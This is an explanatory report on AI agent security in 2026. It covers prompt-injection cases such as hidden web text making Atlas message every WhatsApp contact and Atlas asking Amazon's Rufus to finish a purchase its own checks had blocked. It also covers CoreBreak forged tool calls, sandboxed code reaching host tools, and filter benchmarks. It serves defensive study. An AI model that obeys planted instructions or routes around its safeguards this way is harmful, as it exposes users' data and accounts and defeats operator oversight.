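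Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration in which planted text led Manus to open an internal development server to the internet and share the login details. There was no warning, and the tool that opened the server ran without human approval or any other security control.

### More demonstrations in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar routes. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and agents' stored memory.

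In August, the security firm Zenity presented more than 20 problems in AI browsers and browser extensions from five companies. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes two tests with OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the researchers considered the best-protected product they tried.

In one test, researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page led the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact, inviting them to do the same. Atlas had filters, but according to Gulf News these could only catch threats in English, and the researchers worded their instructions to get past them. They also mixed the planted instructions with the user's request, which made it harder for the agent to tell the two apart.

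In the other test, OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did. The workaround required no planted text. OpenAI's check covered what Atlas did itself but not what it could ask another company's agent to do. Zenity had reported its findings in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

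A firewall can help deliver the text it blocks. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes a technique reported by the security company Tenet. The firewall stops a hostile request from reaching the application but records its text in a log, which an agent later reads as data. Nothing checks the text again before it reaches the model. Tenet says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this is a vendor's estimate of how many are exposed, not how many have been attacked.

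Outsiders can also get content through the user-input link. The United Nations University (UNU) describes CoSnitch, a flaw in Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot. A URL can fill in a Copilot message, but the user normally has to press Enter to send it. CoSnitch skipped that step, so an attacker's prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. The prompt ran with the user's permissions, which could include access to Gmail and Google Drive, and the researchers used the flaw to extract whole emails.

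### How common are real attacks?

These demonstrations don't show how often criminals attack agents or how often they succeed. Public records are also incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for flaws that let text on GitHub hijack their agents, but published no advisories and requested no CVE numbers. Customers on older versions may never learn that they are exposed, and a count of incidents based on public advisories would miss these flaws.

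Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for planted text in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Google first searched for common phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

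The later stages were necessary because the phrase search mostly turned up research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A filter on an agent's web tool would have the same problem whenever a user asked about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine instructions weren't attacks either. Some were pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone, and some asked them to add useful context to a summary. Other site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or to stay off their site. One page tried to lure agents to a second page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer. Most of these looked to Google like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It considered the deletion attempt it examined unlikely to succeed.

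Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no totals, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also counts planted instructions whether or not any agent read or obeyed them.

The search would have missed some kinds of attack. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any page behind a login, so it can't include private email, which carried both EchoLeak and the Manus attack. Searching for well-known phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks. The EchoLeak email was deliberately written without such phrases, and a web page written the same way could pass Google's first stage unnoticed. Google acknowledges that it may miss uncommon wording and that the unsophisticated attacks it found might be only some of those that exist. Its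 finding that attackers hadn't yet adopted the published research at scale is still useful, but it applies to the public web in early 2026.

Tests of email agents differ widely on how easily an attack succeeds. *Control at Stake* (2025) tested 1,404 combinations of agent application, language model and email service. The researchers took control of every one, in an average of 2.03 attempts.

In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports the opposite result. He invited the public to email his assistant and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had added only a few lines of instructions against it. He suspects a weaker model would have done worse.

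His test was easier for the agent than a real attack in some ways. The agent was instructed not to reply to emails, so most attackers got no feedback to help them improve. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, whereas a real attacker's email might be one among a hundred ordinary ones. Obvious attacks also made the agent more likely to treat other emails in the same batch as suspicious, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately.

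Six thousand failures also don't rule out a low success rate. If one attempt in 3,000 worked and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who can send millions of emails might be content with that rate. Still, the experiment is good evidence that not every planted instruction will hijack every agent, though someone who read only *Control at Stake* might conclude otherwise.

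### What would another filter have changed?

In some cases, nothing checked the content on a link. In others, a check missed the content or caught it too late. The table sorts the cases accordingly.

| Case | Way in | Harmful step | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | Public issue | Pull request with private data | Link not checked |
| Manus, earlier case | Untrusted data | Internal server opened to the internet | Link not checked |
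| Atlas and Rufus | Request from Atlas | Purchase by a second agent | Link not checked |
| Ghostjacking | Firewall log | Agent treats logged text as trustworthy | Link not checked |
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address containing internal data | Content missed |
| Superhuman | Email | Private mail sent to an outside form | Content missed |
| Atlas and WhatsApp | Web page | Messages to all contacts | Content missed |
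| Manus, Salt Labs | Email | Code run on a server | Check too late |

Whether a new filter would fix an unchecked link depends on what the filter detects, though this seems to be the easiest failure to repair. GitHub's scan for secrets checks the link through which Invariant's data escaped, but it would probably have allowed the pull request. An injection detector on the issue list might have caught the planted text, if it was better than the detectors Invariant mentions. In the Rufus case, the link carried only an ordinary request to buy a tablet, so to block it a filter would also have needed a record that OpenAI's protections had just refused the same purchase.

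A second filter might catch content that the first one missed, but an attacker can reword the text to get past both. A stricter check on the model's output seems more promising, because a developer can list every notation that the display program turns into a link or an image. If the program had refused to load outside images, EchoLeak would have worked only if the employee clicked a link, even though the model had followed the planted instructions. Such a check wouldn't protect an agent with an email tool, because sending data to outside addresses is part of that tool's purpose.

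In the Salt Labs case, another filter after the code had run would have changed nothing. The harness could have held the code until the existing check finished, just as an input guardrail can be made to finish before the model starts. But the content was encoded, and the check may have detected the danger only after Manus decoded it. If so, an earlier check would have found nothing suspicious. A rule against running anything from an email as code would have worked without any need to read the encoded text.

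## How can a tool run when no model has asked for it?

In most of the attacks described so far, hostile text had to reach a model and cause it to act. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws that let an attacker run a tool without manipulating a model. The attacker could give the harness a forged request or approval, and the harness would run the tool as if a model had called it. Ingber and Ivgi named this pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the two, co-founders of the company Stealth, found the flaws in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers.

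In several of the attacks the model never ran, so filters on its input and output had nothing to inspect. Safety instructions in the system prompt had no effect for the same reason.

A harness sometimes has a good reason to run a tool without querying the model. For example, if the support agent generates a call to send an email and the harness waits for a manager's approval, the harness only needs to run the stored call once the approval arrives. The flaws at AWS and Google arose because someone else could write part of the conversation that the harness continued from. Vercel's flaws were in the connection between a coding agent in an isolated environment and the tools outside that environment.

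The severity scores below use CVSS 4.0, a common scale for security flaws that runs from 0 to 10.

| Product | Record | Severity | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | Authenticated access to the harness | On AWS's servers by 31 July |
| Google ADK for Python, confirmations | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | A way to add or change events in the session history | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
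| Google ADK for Python, resumable mode | No CVE | None | A way to submit a user event containing a tool call | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel harness for Codex | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | Version 1.0.29, 10 July |
| Vercel harness for OpenCode | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | Version 1.0.28, 10 July |

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

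AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, includes a ready-made harness that applications call through an interface named InvokeHarness. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the newest message in a request contained a tool-call block, the harness could run the named tool directly, without checking whether the model had produced the block.

Typing a tool call into a chat window wouldn't normally have worked, because the application would have sent it as text. The attacker had to control the structure of the message. They also needed authenticated access, but not necessarily their own credentials. A company's website might log in to AgentCore on behalf of all its customers. If the website forwards message data from the browser unchanged, an attacker can write the contents of an authenticated request to the harness.

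AWS points out that an attacker could run only the tools configured on that harness. How much this limits the damage depends on the tools. With the support agent from the ticket example, an attacker could have looked up a customer and emailed the record without planting anything in a ticket. The harness also has a built-in shell tool that can run commands on the agent's machine, and AWS uses that tool in its example of a request the harness now rejects.

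The fix rejects any request whose final message contains a tool-call block, before the request reaches the agent loop. AWS applied it to the managed service, so customers didn't have to install anything, and announced it on 4 August.

AWS also revised how it divides responsibilities between itself and its customers. A mirror site's June 2026 copy of AWS's *Security and access controls* described all input to InvokeHarness as trusted and left developers to filter out unwanted blocks. By November, AWS listed the structure of requests among its own responsibilities. Customers are still responsible for the meaning of the messages and for several settings that a caller can change. One of these settings lets a caller point the harness to their own "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that the harness gives to the agent. A website that forwards whole requests from strangers is therefore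 still exposed, though the attacker now has to go through the model.

### Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require confirmation before a sensitive tool runs. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a security practitioner's analysis, ADK issues a confirmation request with an ID, and the approver sends back a response with the same ID. ADK then runs the tool.

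Before version 2.5.0, ADK accepted the response without verifying that the tool it approved belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call in the session history. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists these missing checks.

An attacker who could insert events into that history could therefore approve a call that no model had made, or change the arguments of a genuine call. For instance, a manager might have approved a refund of £20 and the harness might have paid £2,000. Human approval is supposed to catch bad decisions by the model, but here the wrong action could follow even if the human and the model both behaved correctly.

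trackr.live notes that an approval logged before the fix doesn't by itself prove that the approved call was the one that ran. Most of these records are presumably accurate, but a company that needs to be certain about a particular payment would have to check the approval against other evidence, such as the payment system's log.

Google's score of 9.3 is the highest of the group, partly because Google assumed that the attacker needs no account. Whether that assumption holds for an application depends on who can write to its session history. A public chat service that accepts raw events from the browser is much more exposed than an internal tool that creates every event on its own server.

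The same release also fixed a flaw in ADK's resumable mode, which lets an agent continue a paused run. ADK accepted user-written events that contained function calls, its term for tool calls, so it could run any registered tool. It now rejects function calls in user messages.

Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google issued a CVE only for the forged confirmations because those affect the default configuration, while resumable mode is optional. Updating to 2.5.0 fixes both flaws. But a security team that relies on the CVE and copies only the confirmation checks into an older version would leave resumable mode vulnerable.

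### Vercel's harness packages

Vercel's packages connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the code it runs, but the application can give it tools that run outside the sandbox, on the host. A relay passes requests from the sandbox to these tools.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the OpenCode relay accepted a request if the command line that started the sending process contained the path of an approved helper script. Malicious code in the sandbox could pass this check without being the approved script, then use the host's tools to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the same weakness in the Codex package.

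The attack required Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox. The last condition is often met, because coding agents install packages and run build scripts that strangers wrote. The sandbox exists to keep such code away from the host, but Vercel's flaw let it reach the host through the tools.

Vercel replaced the command-line test with one-time authorisations. For anyone who couldn't update, the advisories recommended avoiding untrusted repositories and dependencies, or giving the agent only harmless host tools.

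The description in the Codex record names the OpenCode package, so a team that searches by package name could get the wrong version number. The Hacker News used the advisories on GitHub to match the packages to their fixes.

### Did attackers use these flaws?

The public records contain no confirmed attack. The Hacker News found nothing in the vendors' advisories about whether anyone had used the flaws before the fixes. The researchers sent working demonstrations to the vendors but haven't published them.

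OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) and *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), which track the AWS and Google flaws, rate exploitation as "none". As of November, neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is only mildly reassuring, because such records depend on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it.

The security company Positive Technologies' database entry for the Codex flaw, *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode*, mentions reports of real-world exploitation but names no incident. NVD's record of the same flaw mentions no attacks, so the claim needs confirmation.

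Companies could look for evidence of forged calls in their traces, the detailed logs of what an agent did. trackr.live recommends searching for any tool run that no earlier model turn accounts for. Comparing only the first tool run in a trace with the first model turn would miss a forged call later in the same task. If the logging system drops some records, ordinary tool runs will look like attacks. A company that kept no traces before the fixes may never find out whether it was attacked, since a basic log of who called the service doesn't necessarily include the messages.

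### Ways to establish where a call came from

A filter placed just before the tool might still run when the model doesn't. But a forged call can be identical to a genuine one, so its content doesn't show who wrote it. The harness needs separate evidence of the call's origin, or provenance, which the vendors' fixes provide in different ways.

**Rejecting calls from outside.** AWS no longer lets callers end a request with a tool call. Enforcing this is simple when the harness runs every tool, but some tools run in the customer's own application, which has to send back a result. According to trackr.live, AWS's documentation in August had the application return both the model's call and the result. By November, AWS described a safer arrangement in which the harness stores the model's call and the application returns only the matching result. The application could still send a false result, but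 the harness no longer relies on it for a copy of the call.

ADK now compares a confirmation with the tool and arguments in the session history. This check works only if the history is reliable, because an attacker who could rewrite both the original call and the approval could make them match. Rejecting function calls in user messages blocks one way of doing this, but developers still have to control who can write to the stored session.

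When Vercel's relay detects a tool call from the model, it creates a short-lived, single-use authorisation for that exact tool and input. A request from the sandbox must match the authorisation, so malicious code can no longer choose a tool or change its arguments. At most, it might send the same request before the legitimate process does.

Sometimes the harness doesn't store the conversation, and the user's browser sends it back with each request. The harness then has no record of its own to compare with an approval. It can instead sign each approval request it issues and check the signature when the browser sends the data back.

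Vercel added signed approvals as an option in version 7 of its AI SDK, a broader toolkit for building AI applications. They use HMAC, a standard method in which the server computes a short code

t = HMAC(k, m)

from a secret key k and the data m it wants to protect, such as the tool's name and arguments. If somebody changes m, the old code no longer matches, and they can't compute a new one without k. An exact copy of an earlier approval would still pass, however, unless the signed data includes something like an expiry time or an ID that the server accepts only once.

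Vercel added the option to sign approvals because of a different finding, that a client could forge them. It merged the fix on 10 June and credited Anthropic's security team and its model Claude with reporting the problem. Vercel also began checking a tool's inputs again before resuming a paused call. Developers have to turn the signatures on, so an application doesn't get them just by updating.

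These checks establish that a call is authentic, but not that it is a good idea. In the ticket 4821 example, the attacker influenced the model instead of bypassing it, so the call to email the customer's record came from the model and would have passed every check. Stopping that email would require another control, such as a permission rule that limits where the agent can send records.

### The dispute over Strands

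AWS's fix covers only its managed service. Ingber and Ivgi say the AgentCore harness uses Strands, the open-source toolkit whose hooks AWS recommends for adding filters. The Python version of Strands has a similar shortcut. If the newest message includes a tool call, the agent skips the model and runs the tool.

In April, months before the conference, someone warned in a pull request that tool calls from outside could run without the model, and proposed removing the shortcut. The pull request was closed on 19 June without any change to the code. On 5 August, The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the main version.

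According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS told them that the behaviour was the customer's responsibility, and changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now warns developers that whoever writes such a block directly chooses the tool and its arguments. It advises them to build the history from their own application's records or, if they have to accept history from outside, to remove tool calls from the end of it. The sample code repeats this removal until the last message contains no tool call, because deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end.

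AWS has a reasonable argument. trackr.live describes the shortcut as a legitimate way to resume work that is dangerous only when an application lets outsiders write the history. Many Strands applications accept only plain text from users, so the flaw doesn't affect them. Removing the shortcut also wouldn't make history written by outsiders safe, because a forged tool result could still mislead the model.

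But AWS's own service is a good reason to change the code. If the researchers are right that AgentCore uses Strands, then AWS itself let callers' messages reach the shortcut. Other developers, who know the library less well, could easily do the same. Strands also has a narrower mechanism that restores a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption. The library could perhaps use that by default and make the broader shortcut optional. This might require changes to some existing applications, but it would protect developers who never read the warning.

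AWS's position on customers' own code was much the same in November. Customers can run their own agents on AgentCore Runtime, the hosting service beneath the managed harness, but AWS says it provides "no server-side protection" there against tool calls written by the caller. It tells developers to check that the prompt is a string and to reject or remove tool-call blocks. trackr.live warns about code that supplies a default prompt when the field is empty but never checks the type of the caller's input. Such code can appear to validate input, yet it would pass a list of blocks straight to the agent.

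## Why does the gap keep reappearing?

AWS, Google, GitHub, Microsoft and Vercel have all had to fix flaws in the links between models and tools. These companies have capable security teams, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is also older than language models, and security researchers described it in the 1970s and 1980s, when it affected compilers and file systems.

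### Checks that don't cover every access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Filters on the user's message and the final answer don't meet this requirement, because the support agent looks up customers and sends email between those two checks.

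Saltzer and Schroeder also explain what the principle requires in practice, and several of the agent flaws violate those requirements. The checks must apply during recovery as well as normal operation, but Google's ADK accepted forged calls when it resumed a paused run. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which AgentCore lacked when it ran tool calls written by a caller. Designers should also be skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, which is roughly what Claude Desktop's "Always Allow" option does. If a user approves a tool during a harmless task, the approval still applies after the agent has read a stranger's text.

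Putting a content filter on every link would still not achieve complete mediation, which requires checking that each access is authorized. A filter could search every tool call for abusive language without checking whether anyone had a right to the customer's record. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly criticizes Llama Guard, a family of filter models, because its verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

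Checking authority isn't always enough either. In the GitHub leak, the agent used the account holder's own permissions, so GitHub's checks presumably worked correctly each time.

### The support agent as a confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can cause harm even when every permission check gives the right answer. The example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing information was in the same directory.

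A customer gave a compiler the name of the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing information. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

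The support agent is in a similar position. The company allows it to look up customers and send email. Whoever wrote ticket 4821 can't do either, but the agent does both for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Hardy considered adding checks to the compiler and found a problem with each. The compiler couldn't block writes to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't block writes to its own directory either, because some people had legitimate access to it. Banning the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. A filter on the support agent's emails has much the same problem, because customers do ask for invoices to be sent to new addresses.

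Tymshare then let programs state which of their two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and someone without access to the billing file could not have supplied one for it.

An agent is harder to fix than a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the original problem: the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt; its authority comes through a chain of people, companies, programs and other agents; and the attacker's request arrives inside a document, email or tool response instead of as an explicit command. The last difference matters most for the ticket, because the support agent has to work out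 from the text who is asking for what, while Tymshare's compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own.

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection involved a similar confusion, which developers fixed with parameterised queries. A website that lets visitors look up tickets by name might use this one:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE customer_name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the question mark, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

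An agent's messages don't guarantee the same protection, although they appear to. The harness puts the ticket in a block labelled as a tool result, apart from the user's question. But before the model runs, software joins these blocks into a single sequence of tokens with markers between them, and nothing forces the model to treat the text on either side of a marker differently.

David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to prioritize real instructions, and mark data more clearly. In his view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

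Models vary widely in how often they confuse the two. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials, and 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. The wording mattered too. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, ignored all the crude injections but attempted the action in 57% of trials when the text was tied to the task.

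These were attempts in a sandbox rather than breaches, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. Still, the results suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of filter. A company that picks a cheaper model for a busy support desk may be accepting more risk than it realises.

The shared stream can't explain the CoreBreak flaws, since the attacker didn't have to mislead a model. AgentCore's flaw was closer to SQL injection. The harness treated a block of data from the caller as a command, and AWS could stop that with a fixed rule.

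### New tools and sub-agents

Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Developers add tools to agents all the time. A support agent that can only read tickets can't email a customer's record to anyone. If a developer adds tools for customer lookup and email, the ticket tool becomes part of a route for stealing data, even though its code and filter haven't changed.

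The number of such routes grows faster than the number of tools. If the result of any tool can influence a later call to any other, an agent with n tools has n(n − 1) routes from one tool to another. The support agent's three tools give 6 routes, and 20 tools would give 380. Connecting a single MCP server can add many tools at once. Most of these routes are probably harmless, but a developer who reviews one tool at a time won't find the dangerous ones.

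Limits on the original task can also get lost when one agent hands work to a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives a constructed example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential and makes the payment. The service that receives the call can confirm which program made it, but not that a stranger's email caused it.

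According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models are particularly prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt. An agent may accept another agent's message as a legitimate instruction. Atlas's request to Rufus worked much like this. AWS notes that filters around each agent's model don't inspect data that passes between agents at the tool layer, so these filters may not help.

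Coverage can also change when a developer replaces a component. Strands Agents works with several model providers, which implement guardrails differently. A team that switches to a cheaper provider might keep the same tools and agent code but lose a guardrail.

### Cost, defaults and divided responsibility

A filter that consults a model adds that model's response time to every decision. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) argues that this delay confines such filters to conversational turns. The paper proposes a rule-based check as an alternative, so it has some reason to stress the delay. Foundry and Bedrock now offer checks at the tool boundary, so the delay clearly isn't prohibitive for everyone. Nor does it explain why a guardrail in Converse skips tool results, since the guardrail is already checking text in the same request and one more field would presumably add little time.

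Ease of installation may matter more. In Toyoda and colleagues' survey of deployed systems, gateways are the largest group, and ActPlane is the only kernel-level control. A company has to install a kernel control on the machine where the agent runs and sort through records from unrelated programs. A gateway checks fewer actions but is easier to add.

Defaults probably explain more of the gap than running costs do. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three limit which tools an agent can use. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a fixed rule and refuses calls that break it. Stripe's toolkit, for example, restricts an agent's actions but passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies.

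In a test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability in LangChain, because the toolkits leave checks on such calls to the developer. *AgentTrust* also finds that LangChain and LlamaIndex provide hooks but no built-in safety rules. Both papers propose their own controls to fill this gap, but their descriptions of the toolkits can be checked against the public code.

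The toolkit's maintainers reasonably leave the rule to others because they can't know which payout account is the right one. The developer knows the right account but may assume that the toolkit or the guardrail enforces the rule. Responsibility was divided the same way in the dispute over Strands.

A toolkit could still refuse to run sensitive tools until the developer writes a rule. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this kind of default. When a system allows only what somebody has permitted, a mistake usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain. Most filters instead allow everything except what they detect as bad, so a mistake lets something through, and nobody may notice. When a developer mistypes a NeMo setting or configures a Foundry check for an unsupported tool, the agent keeps working normally.

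The gap can remain even when filters are compulsory. AWS lets administrators require a guardrail on model calls across a whole account, but if the applications use the Converse API, that guardrail skips tool calls and results. A company could therefore report that it filters every model call while having no filter on its tool links.

Researchers may also have paid too little attention to tools. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with what it calls the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, and four (4.7%) with the action layer, which includes tool misuse. These shares probably exaggerate the neglect of tools, because prompt injection through a tool result counts as a perception problem. Hossain and colleagues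 blame the insecurity of agents on weak isolation between the layers, which lets a problem in one spread to the others. In the ticket example, a problem with what the agent read spread to its actions in this way.

### What better coverage can and can't remove

Some of these causes may be temporary. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases and few had mitigated the risk. After a decade of breaches, better defaults and approaches made the attacks rare. He tells this history as a warning, but it also gives some reason for optimism, because developers don't all have to become security experts if their tools are safe by default.

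Vendors did add checks during 2026. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that guardrails could check the inputs of every call through its gateway to tools, agents and models, as well as the outputs of authorised actions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December AWS introduced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes Greenlight, a new AWS service, still in preview, that turns plain-language instructions into rules that can be checked separately from the model.

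The optimistic view seems right about missing hooks, skipped fields, unsafe defaults and forged calls. These are ordinary engineering faults, and developers can test whether a fix works. Progress is uneven, though. According to AWS's documentation, Converse's filters still excluded tool calls and results in November. New tools will also keep creating links that somebody has to filter.

Even with better coverage, models can still act as confused deputies, and they still receive instructions and data in a single stream. SQL injection became rare because toolkits could make a reliable fix the default, and vendors have no equivalent fix for prompts. Verifiable identities don't solve this either. In the invoice example, the payment service could identify the program calling it but couldn't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

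*Kairos* (2026) explains why a monitor with full coverage still makes mistakes. Its monitor runs on the machine that hosts the agent and checks everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. But whether an action is authorised often depends on where a request came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

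Ticket 4821 is an easy case by this standard, because a request for a summary doesn't require sending an email. If the staff member had asked the agent to "deal with" the ticket, sending a document to the customer might have been part of the job. A monitor on every link would receive the ticket, the customer record and the email, but could still not reliably determine whether the company wanted the email sent. *Kairos* lets the monitor hold an action and release it later, which could give a person time to call the customer.

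## How well do filters work when they are placed on the tool links?

A filter on the tool links receives the relevant text but can still misclassify it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often such filters classify text correctly.

### Checking the text or checking the call

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared a filter on what an agent writes with a filter on the tool calls it makes. They used 400 scenarios involving financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on a safety label for each scenario. Four models then went through all of them under four conditions, which makes 1,600 runs per condition:

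- With no filter, every tool call ran.
- With the text check, a tool ran only if the agent's text passed.
- With the call check, the filter evaluated each proposed call before it ran, taking into account the tool's risk, the arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning.
- With the call check and repair, the agent could also revise its plan after a blocked call.

The table shows how often the agents executed an unsafe tool call.

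| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text check | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Call check | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Call check and repair | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The call check reduced unsafe executions by 27%, and adding repair brought the reduction to 33%. Even with repair, about two thirds of the unsafe calls still ran.

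It's less clear that checking the call works better than checking the text. Compared with no filter, the call check made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027) and the text check fell just short (p = 0.060). But when Verma and colleagues compared the two checks directly, the difference between 8.1% and 7.7% could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.744). The extra benefit of repair wasn't significant either.

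Claude accounts for much of this. When Claude declined a task in its text, it usually didn't call the tool either, so the text check worked unusually well for it. For the other three models, the average unsafe rate was 11.5% with no filter, 10.0% with the text check and 8.0% with the call check. The call check therefore seems to help those models more than the text check does, though leaving out one model after seeing the results makes this weak evidence.

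Choosing a model by its chat behaviour is risky if the model will use tools. In a separate test of written answers, GPT-5.3 failed less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but it executed unsafe tool calls twice as often. Verma and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's focus on coding agents made GPT-5.3 more likely to use tools in general.

The results also varied by type of task. With repair, unsafe access to healthcare data fell to zero, while unsafe system administration fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%. A company whose agent manages servers would therefore see a much smaller reduction from this filter than the average.

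The filters did little harm to legitimate work. The call check wrongly flagged 2.2% of cases, and the share of completed tasks stayed at 70 to 71% in every condition. However, a chart in the same paper shows completion rates of 34 to 38%, and Verma and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The rates in the chart are also stable across conditions.

The number of runs has a similar problem. Every unsafe rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, which is what 250 scenarios per model would produce, and the significance tests fit about 1,000 runs per condition better than 1,600. The researchers may have left some scenarios out of these calculations. They also work for the company that makes RAIL Guard. The experiment used fixed scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone trying to get past it.

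### Misses and false alarms on tool calls

A low rate of unsafe calls can come from a good filter or from a model that rarely attempts them. To separate the two, researchers test filters on recorded tool calls already labeled for safety. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, TS-Bench, built from the logs of agents in existing safety benchmarks. The filter has to decide whether each call is safe to run, based on the user's request and everything that happened before the call.

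TS-Bench's evaluation set has 7,188 calls from three sources. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. AgentDojo simulates office work such as banking and email, with planted instructions in some tool results. ASB mixes several kinds of attack, including harmful tools.

The table covers the first two sources. Mou and colleagues don't report the share of false alarms, but it follows from the accuracy and detection rates they do report.

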